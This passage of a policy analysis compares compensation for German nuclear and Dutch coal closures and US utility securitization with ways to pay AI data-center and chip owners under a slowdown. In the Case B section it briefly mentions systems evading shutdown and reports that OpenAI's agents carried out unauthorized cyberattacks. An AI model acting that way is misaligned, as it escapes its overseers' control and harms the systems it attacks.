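Vattenfall could also put pressure on Germany through investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor claims damages from a government under an investment treaty. The investor usually doesn't have to win in the national courts first. Typically each side picks one arbitrator and a third presides. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, whether the government broke the treaty, and if so, how much the government owes. It can award money but can't repeal a law.

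Vattenfall based its claim on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. It could use the treaty because it was Swedish, while the German companies RWE and E.ON couldn't use it against their own government. *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a case record from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, lists a claim for €4.7 billion before the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group.

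Vattenfall's claims included indirect expropriation, in which a government leaves the owner in possession but destroys most of the investment's value. This concept is broader than the German definition of expropriation, so the Constitutional Court's ruling didn't settle the matter. Vattenfall also alleged a breach of "fair and equitable treatment", a standard that tribunals have often applied when a government reverses a policy that investors relied on.

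The case was settled before the tribunal decided whether Germany was liable. Nobody knows whether Vattenfall would have won or how much it would have received, so the €4.7 billion is only the amount it asked for.

In *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, the arbitration lawyer Boué (2021) argued that Germany gave in just as the claim was becoming worthless. He thought Vattenfall couldn't have expected much more than the €1.4 billion it got even if it had won, because investors usually inflate their claims. He also doubted that it could have collected an award. In 2018, in *Achmea*, the European Court of Justice had rejected arbitration under a treaty between two EU countries. On March 3, 2021, an adviser to that court concluded that the same reasoning applied to the Energy Charter Treaty. Germany announced its settlement two days later.

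Boué's argument about the arbitration is fairly strong, though courts outside the EU might still have enforced an award. But it leaves out the Constitutional Court, which had twice told Germany to compensate Vattenfall, so Germany would have owed something even if the arbitration had collapsed. Germany also paid RWE, which had no treaty claim, the same price per MWh of lost output as Vattenfall, though the arbitration may have raised the price for both.

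### What the 2021 settlement paid for

The German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* puts total compensation at about €2.428 billion. The environment ministry's summary of the talks with the utilities, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, divides it as follows.

| € million | Lost output | Devalued investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | – | 1,425 |
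| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | – | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

IISD's *European Energy Disputes Update* gives a total of €2.8 billion, which doesn't match these payments.

The government paid RWE €33.22 per MWh for 25.9 TWh of lost output and paid Vattenfall the same price for 35.3 TWh. Vattenfall sold another 13 TWh of its allowance to E.ON, which still had plants running. E.ON would pay no more than €13.92 per MWh and Vattenfall would accept no less, according to the contract, Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). The government paid Vattenfall the remaining €19.30 per MWh. The court had been right that a company in Vattenfall's position would get a poor price from its competitors.

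In return, the companies dropped every pending case, including the arbitration, and gave up the right to bring new ones over the closures. The contract, whose stated aim is lasting legal peace, left the closing dates unchanged.

Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* reports that Friends of the Earth Germany (BUND) welcomed the agreement but called the sum much too high. Jochen Flasbarth, the environment ministry's state secretary, replied that it was well below what the companies had expected and what Vattenfall had sought in Washington. In Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*, chief executive Anna Borg called the deal a "conservative implementation" of the court rulings.

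Flasbarth's comparison with the arbitration claim is weak if claimants routinely ask for too much. The price per MWh is more informative, and on its face it supports BUND. The companies received more than the 2020 average market price of €30.50 per MWh for power they never produced, without having to buy fuel. But the plants would have sold this power over many years at different prices, and the owners waited up to a decade for the money. The contract's only explanation of the price is that the parties derived it from current market conditions, so it is hard to check.

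The payments for devalued investments look much less generous. E.ON said it had spent several hundred million euros on extending the life of its plants (FluxEnergie, *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court on the 13th amendment*), but it received €42.5 million. The gap may partly reflect an inflated claim, but the court had also limited protection to spending made within a period of less than five months.

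### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands gave the owners of its coal plants a long warning instead of a payment. The government announced in 2018 that it would end coal power, and a 2019 law requires power plants to stop burning coal by 2030. RWE and Uniper had reason to be upset, because RWE had opened its Eemshaven plant in 2015 and Uniper its Maasvlakte plant in 2016, and both would have to stop burning coal after about 15 years.

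RWE sought €1.4 billion in compensation and Uniper €1 billion, according to *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations. Mining Weekly's *Energy giants lose bid to win compensation for forced coal plant closures* reports that the companies argued the government had invited them to build the plants. The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the owners wanted taxpayers to cover bad investments.

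On November 30, 2022, the District Court of The Hague ruled against the companies. According to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*, the judges accepted that the ban interfered with the owners' property but considered it lawful and proportionate. They found that the government had adequately considered the owners' interests and that the owners should have seen a ban coming. Both companies appealed.

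Uniper and RWE had also filed arbitration claims under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2021. Uniper's claim ended for reasons unrelated to the ban, after the German government took over the company in late 2022 and asked it to withdraw. The tribunal closed the case on March 17, 2023, with each side paying its own costs. RWE's claim ran into the EU law problem that Boué had described. A court in Cologne held in 2022 that the treaty claims were inadmissible, and a higher court confirmed this in 2023, according to SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible*. The German ruling couldn't stop the tribunal directly, but it made an award harder to use. By that point the arbitration had cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million, and neither company had won any compensation.

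Notice alone may not explain the different outcomes, because the two cases differ in other ways. The Dutch ruling came from a court of first instance under a different constitution. The Dutch law also banned a fuel, so an owner could in principle keep the plant and burn something else. Perhaps most importantly, Vattenfall and RWE held allowances that the German state had given them as compensation, while the Dutch companies seem to have had only a government's encouragement to build, which apparently didn't amount to a promise that they could burn coal indefinitely.

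### Timing, notice and policy reversals

Closing first worked in the sense that the lawsuits didn't reopen any reactors. The owners could argue about money, but they couldn't delay the closures by refusing an offer, as a coal company still negotiating could. This is a considerable advantage for a government that considers a danger urgent.

Waiting may also have made the loss easier to measure. In 2016, forecasts of RWE's unusable output ranged from 36 to 42 TWh, but the 2021 settlement covered only 25.9 TWh. At the agreed price, the difference is worth roughly €330 million to €540 million. Some of it may reflect bargaining, but by then both sides could see how much the remaining plants had produced. With coal, Germany agreed on fixed sums first and then had to defend forecasts that reached into the 2050s.

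But Germany spent ten years in court without knowing what it owed, and the final bill was several times what it had expected in 2018. A government with weaker finances, or one facing many more owners, might not want to take that risk.

Germany's policy reversals mattered more than its decision to close the plants before paying. It could cancel what it had given the plant owners in 2010 almost for free, but it had to pay for breaking the agreement it had negotiated with them in 2002. A government that negotiated a gradual AI slowdown might also have to pay if it later needed to move faster. If it had promised data-center owners a fixed amount of training in return for their consent, then under the German court's reasoning that promise would be better protected than the owners' original freedom to train whatever they liked. American courts or treaty tribunals might not agree.

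Giving owners notice costs a government less than compensating them, but an AI slowdown meant to prevent a near-term danger could hardly wait a decade, as the Dutch coal ban did. Shorter notice might be enough. Two years' notice protects only a small part of the value of a power plant that can run for decades, but AI chips lose value so quickly that their owners could earn much of their money back before a limit took effect. Notice would do less for the owners of the buildings and power connections, which last longer.

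## How do US utilities recover the cost of plants they retire early, and could AI owners be paid the same way?

When a US utility retires a plant early, its customers usually cover the cost through their electricity bills, whereas Germany's government paid the owners of its coal and nuclear plants itself. Thirteen states have laws meant to lower this cost through ratepayer-backed securitization, according to the *Electricity Affordability Toolkit* (2025) from RMI, a US clean-energy nonprofit. The utility gets its money back at once from the sale of low-interest bonds, and its customers pay off the bonds through a compulsory charge.

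### Why a utility keeps an old plant open

In most states, a public commission sets the prices a utility can charge. *Securitization of Coal Plant Retirements* (Eisenberg and Winston, 2022) divides these prices into three parts: the cost of supplying power, repayment of what the utility invested in its plants, and a permitted return on that investment. The utility earns the return only on the undepreciated balance, which is the part of the investment that customers have not yet repaid. If the balance is $500 million and the permitted return is 9%, customers pay a return of $45 million in the first year, on top of the repayment. Lenders get part of the $45 million as interest, and shareholders keep the rest.

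If customers repay the $500 million early, the utility stops earning a return on it. If the utility closes the plant and leaves the balance on its books, the commission may cut the return, because customers get nothing from a closed plant. *Using Securitization to Unlocking Benefits for Customers, Utilities, and the State Economy*, an undated advocacy memo in the Missouri commission's files, gives both as reasons utilities keep plants that would be cheaper to replace.

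A utility can avoid both problems by waiting to retire a plant until its balance reaches zero. Canary Media's *In controversial N.C. ratemaking bill, a tool to help retire Duke coal* reported that Duke Energy planned to run 15 coal units until they had fully depreciated, and one plant until 2048. New pollution controls add to the balance, which can delay retirement further. RMI's *Securitization in Action* says that US coal plants still had over $100 billion on the books in 2020, and that utilities had made it possible to run some of them through the 2070s.

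Customers can also lose from an early closure, since they have to pay for the old plant and its replacement at the same time.

### How a securitization works

The Rush Island coal plant in Missouri went through the whole process. Its owner, Ameren Missouri, replaced major boiler parts in 2007 and 2010 without the permit required by the Clean Air Act. In 2019 a federal court ordered the company to install pollution controls. In December 2021 Ameren asked to close the plant instead, and the court set a deadline of October 2024, about 15 years before Ameren had planned to close it.

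The first step is a state law, and Missouri's took effect in August 2021. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *In the Matter of the Petition of Union Electric Company* (2024), the order that approved the Rush Island bonds, lists the costs a utility can recover. These include the undepreciated balance and the cost of dismantling the plant and restoring the site, minus scrap value, insurance money and tax benefits. Forgone profits aren't on the list. The commission also has to find that the early retirement is reasonable and prudent.

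The utility then applies for a financing order, the commission's permission to issue bonds and charge customers for them. Ameren asked for about $512.8 million in November 2023. The commission's staff, consumer advocates and industrial customers could contest the figure, and the disputes included office furniture and the layer of coal at the bottom of the storage pile. The Missouri Public Service Commission allowed about $461.4 million. It also found that customers would pay less, in present value, than under the usual method.

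Next, the utility sets up a special-purpose company to issue the bonds. Ameren sold this company the right to collect the new charge, so Ameren's creditors couldn't claim the money if Ameren went bankrupt.

Nearly all of Ameren's present and future customers must pay the charge, even if Missouri later lets them choose another electricity supplier. The charge changes at regular intervals so that it always brings in what the bondholders are due. If people use less electricity, the charge per kilowatt-hour (kWh) goes up. In North Carolina, the commission can check these adjustments only for arithmetic and clerical errors, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Financing for certain storm and coal plant retirement recovery costs*.

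These protections make the bonds very safe. Ameren Missouri's *Issuance Advice Letter for Securitized Utility Tariff Bonds* (2024) gives the terms of the sale, which closed on December 20, 2024. The company issued $476.1 million of bonds to cover the approved costs plus about $15 million in carrying and financing costs. The bonds had the highest credit rating, paid 4.85% interest and were due to be paid off in 15 years. The first charge was about 0.19 cents per kWh, averaged over all customers, or $1.90 a month for a customer using 1,000 kWh.

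In the last step, the special-purpose company pays the bond money to the utility in exchange for the right to charge customers. Ameren received its money about two months after the deadline for closing the plant.

### Who gains and who gives something up

Suppose a utility has an undepreciated balance of $500 million, which customers repay in equal annual installments. The table compares repayment at a 9% return with repayment through 4.5% bonds, first for a power plant with 20 years of depreciation left and then for an asset with five.

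| $ million | Yearly payment at 9% | Yearly payment at 4.5% | Total saving over the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 54.8 | 38.4 | 327 |
| 5 years | 128.5 | 113.9 | 73 |

Customers save about $16 million a year, or 30%, over 20 years. The utility gets $500 million immediately but can no longer earn a profit on the investment, which the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Securitization* gives as the reason customers save.

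The utility's shareholders aren't necessarily worse off. Payments of $54.8 million a year for 20 years are worth $500 million today to an investor who requires a 9% return, so the exchange is fair. The utility can also put the money into a new plant and earn a return on that, which RMI calls "capital recycling". Shareholders lose if the utility has nothing comparable to invest in, or if the permitted return was higher than they required.

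Customers take on some risk in return for the lower rate. Under the earlier North Carolina rule, which Justia reproduces, the commission could not reduce or cancel the charge once the bonds were issued, even if a later commission decided that the utility had received too much.

AI chips are much closer to the five-year asset, for which customers save almost as much each year, but only for five years. Repaying the same $500 million in bonds over 20 years would cut the yearly payment to $38.4 million, but customers would still be paying 15 years after the old payments would have ended. Discounted at 4.5%, the saving on a five-year asset is about $64 million however long the bonds last, compared with about $212 million for the 20-year plant.

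### What the bonds have paid for

Consumers Energy in Michigan has used the method twice for old power plants. The law firm Akin Gump describes a first bond issue of about $390 million for seven coal units and three gas units. The company estimated that customers would save about $135 million, and the commission reduced that estimate by $35 million.

The second case was larger. Consumers Energy agreed in a 2019 settlement to retire two coal units at its Karn plant by 2023, then asked for $702.8 million, according to *Securitization cases*, a page by the consumer group CUB of Michigan. The commission authorized up to $688.3 million in 2020 and expected savings of about $126 million. Consumers Energy (2023) reported selling $646 million in bonds in December 2023.

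The Michigan Public Service Commission's *In the matter of the application of Consumers Energy Company* (2025) shows how an adjustment works. The bonds and fees required $115.9 million for the coming year, but Consumers had collected $3.8 million too much the year before, so customers would pay $112.1 million. The household charge fell from 0.456 to 0.405 cents per kWh. At the new rate, a home that uses 600 kWh a month would pay about $2.40 a month.

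In *Hemlock Semiconductor Operations, LLC v. Michigan Public Service Commission* (FindLaw), a large industrial customer argued on appeal that its long-term electricity rate exempted it from the Karn charge. The 2025 adjustment still assigned $5.3 million to customers on that type of rate.

Duke Energy's Crystal River nuclear plant in Florida was damaged in 2009, and Duke closed it permanently in 2013 because of the high cost of repairs. Florida's commission approved about $1.313 billion in bonds. It estimated that customers would pay $1.823 billion in total, compared with $2.531 billion under the usual method. The $708 million difference overstates the benefit in today's money because it adds up payments over two decades without discounting them.

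These cases are weak evidence that securitization brings closures forward. Crystal River closed because of damage, and Consumers had agreed to retire the Karn units before it applied for the bonds, though it may have been counting on getting them. Ameren asked to close Rush Island four months after Missouri's securitization law took effect. The law may have made closing the plant more attractive than installing pollution controls, but that year an appeals court had also upheld the order to install them. According to RMI, by 2022 utilities had retired and securitized only 2.7 GW of the nearly 50 GW of coal in ten states that allowed securitization.

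### How state rules differ

North Carolina's 2021 law limited securitization to half of a coal plant's remaining balance. Customers paid the other half through ordinary rates, and the utility could keep earning a return on it. In the 20-year example, customers would pay $46.6 million a year under this limit and get half of the saving. The North Carolina General Assembly's *The Power Bill Reduction Act* (2025) raised the limit to 100%, which made early retirement cheaper. It became law on July 29, 2025, when legislators overrode the governor's veto. The act also dropped the state's goal of cutting power-plant carbon emissions by 70% by 2030, which had been one of the reasons to retire coal plants early.

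Colorado's 2019 law lets the commission approve money for workers and communities that depended on a plant. New Mexico requires a fund for displaced workers, with public meetings on how to spend the community money. Eisenberg and Winston think this aid makes closures fairer and reduces opposition to them. The aid also increases the amount customers have to repay.

New Mexico's law caused some confusion by requiring the "abandonment" of a plant. RMI says some people asked whether a utility could collect the money and then sell the plant to a company that would keep running it. It later became clear that the plant had to be retired. An AI buyout would need even more careful wording, because an owner can close a data center and still sell its chips.

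### The objections

The most common complaint is that customers pay for the utility's bad investments. Eisenberg and Winston quote the Sierra Club's North Carolina branch, which said customers "essentially buy out" Duke's debt on uneconomic coal plants. At Rush Island, customers are paying for a plant that closed after its owner broke the law. The Consumers Council of Missouri opposed the bonds.

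Utilities can reply that customers already owed the balance, so the bonds only reduce the interest they pay. That is a good answer if the commission would otherwise have made customers pay in full. But a commission can refuse to pass on costs it considers imprudent, and it can no longer do so once the bonds are sold.

Environmental groups also worry about how utilities spend the money. RMI noted in 2022 that the state laws that cover reinvestment allow utilities to build new gas plants. Ameren Missouri (2025) says it allocated the Rush Island money to projects including a 200 MW solar plant. But the solar plant entered service in 2024 and the bonds were sold in the last two weeks of that year, so the bonds probably weren't the reason Ameren built it. A hyperscaler could likewise use a buyout payment to build a data center in a country without the restriction. Eisenberg and Winston recommend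 that the law restrict how utilities use the proceeds, and an AI buyout could include a similar condition.

### Why the method doesn't transfer easily to AI

In AI finance, "securitization" usually means that a data center owner sells bonds and repays them from its tenants' rent. If the tenants stop paying, no compulsory charge makes up the difference, and the bondholders can lose money. Unlike a utility's retirement bonds, which pay for a plant that closes, these bonds depend on the data center staying open. In a slowdown, their holders would be among those asking for compensation.

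States wrote their retirement laws for power plants, so applying them to AI requires inference. The biggest difference is probably that nobody already owes data center owners their undepreciated balance. Low-interest bonds save utility customers money because customers would otherwise repay the same balance at a higher rate. If the government closed a data center without a buyout, the public would pay nothing unless a court ordered compensation. A buyout would therefore be a new expense. Bonds could spread it over many years, but they wouldn't replace a more expensive debt that the public already owed.

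No commission has reviewed what AI owners spent, either. Even though regulators follow a utility's accounts for decades, Missouri approved about $51 million less than Ameren requested. AI companies have more freedom in how they depreciate their chips. If an owner bought chips for $600 million two years ago and writes them off evenly over six years, their book value is now $400 million, but over four years it would be $300 million. A government that paid book value would have to impose one schedule on everyone, or it would pay more to owners that depreciate their chips more slowly.

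Book value is also a less reliable guide to what an asset is worth to an unregulated company. The commission sets a utility's return on a plant's book value, so that figure reflects the plant's value to its owner reasonably well. A data center's profits aren't tied to its book value in this way.

Another problem is that bonds take time to issue. Ameren's closed 13 months after it applied, and in that time a chip written off over five years would lose more than a fifth of its original cost on the books. The government could fix the balance on the day the chips stop running, but it would still have little time to save on interest. Long-term bonds would suit the buildings and power connections better than the chips.

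### Who could pay instead of captive customers

Utilities can reliably collect the charge because households can't easily leave their local electricity network. Companies that rent AI chips can switch providers, so a single data center owner that added a buyout charge to its prices would lose its customers. The government would therefore have to collect the money from the whole industry or from taxpayers.

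A levy on computing power could charge owners for each chip or each hour of use. Owners whose facilities stayed open might accept some of the cost, since closures elsewhere would leave them with fewer competitors. But a slowdown would reduce the activity being charged, so a levy on training would raise the least money under the strictest limits. The same companies might also pay the levy and receive the compensation, in which case much of the money would stay within the industry.

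A levy on AI services, such as subscriptions and business use of models, would raise money more reliably if the slowdown restricted training but let people keep using existing models. Repaying $10 billion over ten years at 4.5% takes about $1.26 billion a year. If AI services brought in $50 billion a year, a levy of about 2.5% would cover it. But if a quarter of those sales moved to foreign providers that didn't pay the levy, the rate would have to rise to 3.4%, which would encourage more customers to leave. The government could reduce these losses by also taxing foreign services sold to domestic customers. Congress charged an industry in a similar way when it funded its buyout of tobacco growers' quotas with a levy on tobacco companies.

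Investors would probably demand higher interest on bonds backed by either levy than on utility bonds. People have bought electricity for over a century, while nobody knows how much they will spend on a particular kind of AI service in ten years. The government could guarantee the bonds, but then taxpayers would carry the risk anyway.

General taxation is the simplest option. The federal government can already borrow cheaply without a special-purpose company. If the slowdown is meant to protect everyone from a danger, it also seems reasonable for everyone to contribute. But people who never used AI would be paying some of the richest companies in the world, and the cost would compete openly with other public spending. The best compromise may be for the government to borrow the money and recover part of the cost with a levy on AI services. Bondholders would then be paid even if the levy fell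 short.

Electricity customers could end up paying for an AI slowdown even without a buyout. Utilities that build power plants for data centers may be left with large balances if the data centers close. Where state law allows, the utilities could ask to securitize those balances and charge their remaining customers. RMI warns that large new users can shift costs onto other customers if their contracts are badly designed. It also notes that several states have exempted such users from charges for old plants, reasoning that these users never benefited from the plants. To protect households, states could require data centers to commit to paying for the plants built for them, even if the data centers close early.

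## What would a government be buying from AI owners?

Closing a coal plant ends its emissions, but a data center has several uses. It can train a new AI model one month, serve an existing one the next, and run ordinary cloud work the whole time. A government that paid to close it would lose a lot of harmless computing. Paying for a narrower restriction instead might leave most of the machines running.

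Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange data constantly, so they usually sit at one site or a few closely linked ones. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Each request needs only a few chips, so owners can spread this work over many smaller sites.

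Most advanced AI chips can do both training and inference, so owners could still use them for inference under a ban on training. But the two overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference. AI agents that do research also run on inference. A law that allowed all inference could therefore allow a good deal of AI development.

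Ordinary cloud work, such as hosting websites and databases, mostly runs on general-purpose processors. AI chips are a poor substitute, but the buildings and power connections can serve either kind of machine. Which of these assets lose value depends on the form of the slowdown, and three cases cover most of the proposals:

- **Case A:** a freeze on new construction, while existing data centers keep running.
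- **Case B:** a cap on frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models, while inference continues.
- **Case C:** the idling or removal of advanced chips.

### Case A: a freeze on construction

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, in March 2026. A House version, H.R. 9442, followed on June 24, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Under the Senate bill, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed", so work would also stop at half-built sites. The freeze would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws on several matters, including federal review of AI products before release, a share of AI's gains for workers, and local consent to new data centers.

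The owners of unfinished projects would lose the most. *After the AI Crash* counts over 3,000 data centers planned or under construction in the United States. A company that has only reserved land has little to lose, while one with a half-finished building and chips on order could lose billions. Builders and chipmakers would lose sales, and AI developers would lose capacity they had planned to use.

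Owners of finished data centers might gain from a slowdown, because demand for computing could keep growing while supply could not. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year in rent from finished sites and has spent $6 billion on unfinished ones. If the shortage raises rents by 20%, the company earns an extra $2 billion a year and recovers the $6 billion in three years. Long contracts at fixed rents would delay this gain, but a government that compensated the company for its unfinished sites without counting the higher rents would still overpay.

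The gain might not last, because the bill also bans upgrades. It doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with newer ones would probably count. Existing sites would then fall further behind each year.

Owners of half-built sites would keep their land and power connections, but turning the sites into ordinary data centers could be difficult. The bill covers any site above 20 megawatts (MW) that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, even if it never runs an AI model. To fall outside the bill, an owner would have to build a smaller site, or one with no liquid cooling and less power per rack.

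The bill offers owners no payment. It would also require every AI data center to certify that it has used no public subsidies, which suggests that its supporters might oppose a buyout.

The public would get a limit on the growth of computing power, but the freeze would not stop anyone from training a model. Developers could train larger models than before by moving chips from inference to training.

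### Case B: a cap on frontier training

The closest federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Senator Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, generally meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about a month. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train for a particular purpose) a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that wasn't already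 on the market. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Inference on existing models could continue, but it's less clear how many of them the permanent ban would allow. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), uses a definition that includes systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds that the ban extends to systems with warning signs such as evading shutdown or carrying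 out unauthorized cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July. If the department banned models like these, their owners would lose inference income as well.

The AI Futures Project has proposed other ways to restrict training. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options for the United States, which they call tentative. They think the government could require a slowdown with little setup time, beginning with a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers.

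The next option would allow some training. Companies would have to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether the work in the 25% really concerned safety, because a company that used that share to make its models more powerful would have to publish the results, and its rivals could use them.

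Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier, which would hardly affect the hardware. The last option, which Lifland and colleagues consider ideal if the government can carry it out well, sets a maximum level of risk and has independent assessors enforce it. An owner's loss would then depend on future risk assessments, so it would be very hard to price in advance.

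Under a training cap, AI developers would probably lose more than the companies that own the chips, because investors value developers largely for models they haven't built yet. Chip owners could switch to inference, but if they all did, the price of inference would fall. If 40 of every 100 chips had been training models, moving them all to inference would raise the supply of inference by two-thirds. If rents then fell by 30%, chip owners would lose 30% of their income, including those who had never rented out a chip for training. If demand for AI services were growing fast enough, they might lose very little.

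Developers also rent much of their computing power on long contracts. A developer that could no longer raise money for its next model might stop paying, and a neocloud with heavy debts could then fail even though the law still allowed it to use its chips.

Customers would gain from cheaper AI services. A developer with the best model already on the market could gain too, since it would save the cost of training a successor and no domestic rival could release a better one. A developer whose best model was still unreleased when the pause began would be much worse off.

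Neither the sponsors' summary nor the outline of the AI Futures Project's options includes payments to owners. Press accounts of the superintelligence bill instead describe penalties for violators. Tom's Guide reports that the government could take intellectual property and assets associated with violations, and HK01 reports that it could dissolve companies that break the law. An owner who obeyed the pause would apparently keep its property and bear its own losses.

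Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on November 3, HK01 reported, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, called for a pause on the first day of the new session. Supporters will have to reintroduce this bill and the construction freeze in the new Congress. President Trump, who has resisted stricter oversight, could veto them.

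### Case C: idling or removing advanced chips

Neither federal proposal clearly goes this far. The construction freeze leaves existing chips running, and the sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill provides for destroying superintelligent systems but doesn't mention the chips they run on. MIRI's draft treaty comes closer because governments could buy chips outright. Owners who kept their chips, however, could still use them for permitted work.

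The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would keep developing AI at a slower pace, so most chips would stay in use, which makes the plan closer to a training cap. Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, who would lose the value of their secrets. A hardware buyout wouldn't cover that loss. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Judging by the name, each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down, and owners would then face the losses of Case C, probably without a buyer.

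Chip owners and the lenders who financed the chips would lose the most in this case. Developers would lose income from existing models, and businesses that rely on AI services would have to find substitutes or do without. Owners of any computing power that the law still allowed could charge more for it. The land, buildings, power connections and ordinary servers would remain usable, though a site built around AI chips would probably need costly changes before it suited another tenant.

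### Scrapping, idling, restricting or converting

A government could pay owners to destroy their chips, keep them switched off, restrict what they do, or turn them over to public use. Suppose a cluster of chips is worth 100 today and will be worth 70 in a year, given the 30% yearly fall in computing prices mentioned earlier. Over that year it earns 40 after running costs, or 30 if the owner may use it only for inference. An investor who wants a 10% return would pay 100 for it, since the 40 in earnings and the remaining value of 70 add up to 110. The table shows what each option would cost if the government wanted a one-year pause.

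| Purchase | Payment | Who has the chips a year later | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapping | 100 now | Nobody | Chipmakers can replace them |
| Paid idling | 40 after a year | The owner | Inspectors must check that the chips stay off |
| Restricted use | 10 after a year | The owner | Auditors must check what the chips are doing |
| Public computing | 100 now | The government | Public users could train frontier models |

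Scrapping chips is expensive but easy to check, since a shredded chip needs no further inspection. It makes most sense for a permanent restriction, or when the government doesn't trust the owner to leave the chips unused.

Paying owners to idle their chips follows the model of Germany's lignite standby reserve. A rival country could reasonably worry that the government will switch the chips back on.

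Restricting use is by far the cheapest option in this example, and it lets people keep the services they already use. But while an inspector can tell fairly easily from a site's power use whether its chips are on, telling whether they are serving customers or training a model requires much closer access. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues would give outside auditors extensive access to the companies. Paid idling may be worth its higher cost if the government can't rely on such audits.

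Conversion to public computing would resemble the public cloud in *After the AI Crash*, but cost more, because the government wouldn't be buying at crash prices. The paper says companies should give something in return for any financial relief, such as a public stake in the business. A public cloud wouldn't slow AI unless the law limited what its users could train. With such a limit, the government could recover some of the cost by renting out the chips for permitted work or lending them to universities.

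### Why a pause is closer to a rental

In a temporary pause, the owner gives up the use of the chips and later gets them back. The fair price for the year in the example is therefore 40, the rent the chips would have earned. The government shouldn't add another 30 for their fall in value, because the chips would have lost that much while running, and the rent already covers it. The government would owe more only if the pause caused further harm, for example if customers left for good.

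A power plant that stands idle for two years may be able to run two years longer at the end of its life, so some of its owner's profits are only delayed. The owner of an idle AI chip loses most of the profits from those two years for good, because better chips will be available by the time it restarts. If a worldwide slowdown also held back new chips, the cluster might still be worth 80 after the pause instead of 70, and the owner's loss would fall from 40 to 30.

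The rent should also fall over time. If the cluster keeps losing 30% of its value a year, the fair rent is 40 in the first year, 28 in the second and 19.6 in the third. A contract that paid 40 every year would overpay the owner by 12 in the second year and over 20 in the third. In today's money, the three declining payments add up to about 74, so a three-year pause would cost the government almost three-quarters of the purchase price, and the owner would still have the chips.

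Neither federal bill sets an end date for its restriction, so a government using this approach would need a contract it could renew each year at a rent that falls by formula. Buying the chips and selling them later would cost about the same as renting them if prices moved as expected, but the government would take the loss if prices fell faster. Buildings and power connections last for decades, so a year's rent is a much smaller share of their price, and there is little reason to buy them for a short pause.

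### Buying coal deposits to prevent leakage

All of these purchases are vulnerable to leakage, as Germany's coal closures were. *Buy Coal!* (2012), by the economist Bård Harstad, makes a well-known argument for using purchases to prevent it. Suppose a group of countries wants to cut emissions and the rest of the world won't join. If the group burns less coal, the price falls and other countries burn more. If it mines less, the price rises and other countries mine more.

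Harstad proposes that the group buy certain deposits abroad and leave the coal in the ground. Suppose coal sells for $60 a tonne, and closing the group's own mines would push the price to $70. A foreign deposit that costs $65 a tonne to mine would then open and undo part of the cut. But its owner would make only $5 a tonne, so the group can buy the deposit cheaply. If the next-cheapest deposit costs $90 a tonne to mine, the price can then rise to $70 without any new foreign mine opening. In Harstad's model, the group can then limit its own mining without other countries responding by mining more.

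Harstad's argument about coal deposits doesn't transfer well to chips, because chipmakers can replace the chips a government buys, while nobody can make a new coal deposit. If a government bought 100,000 chips and scrapped them without limiting new sales, the former owner could spend the money on newer ones, and chipmakers would have more reason to expand. The closest thing to a coal deposit is probably the capacity to make advanced chips, which few companies have and takes years to build. The "compute reserve" idea, in which a government would buy most cutting-edge chips directly from manufacturers, is therefore closer to Harstad's proposal than a buyout of data centers would be.

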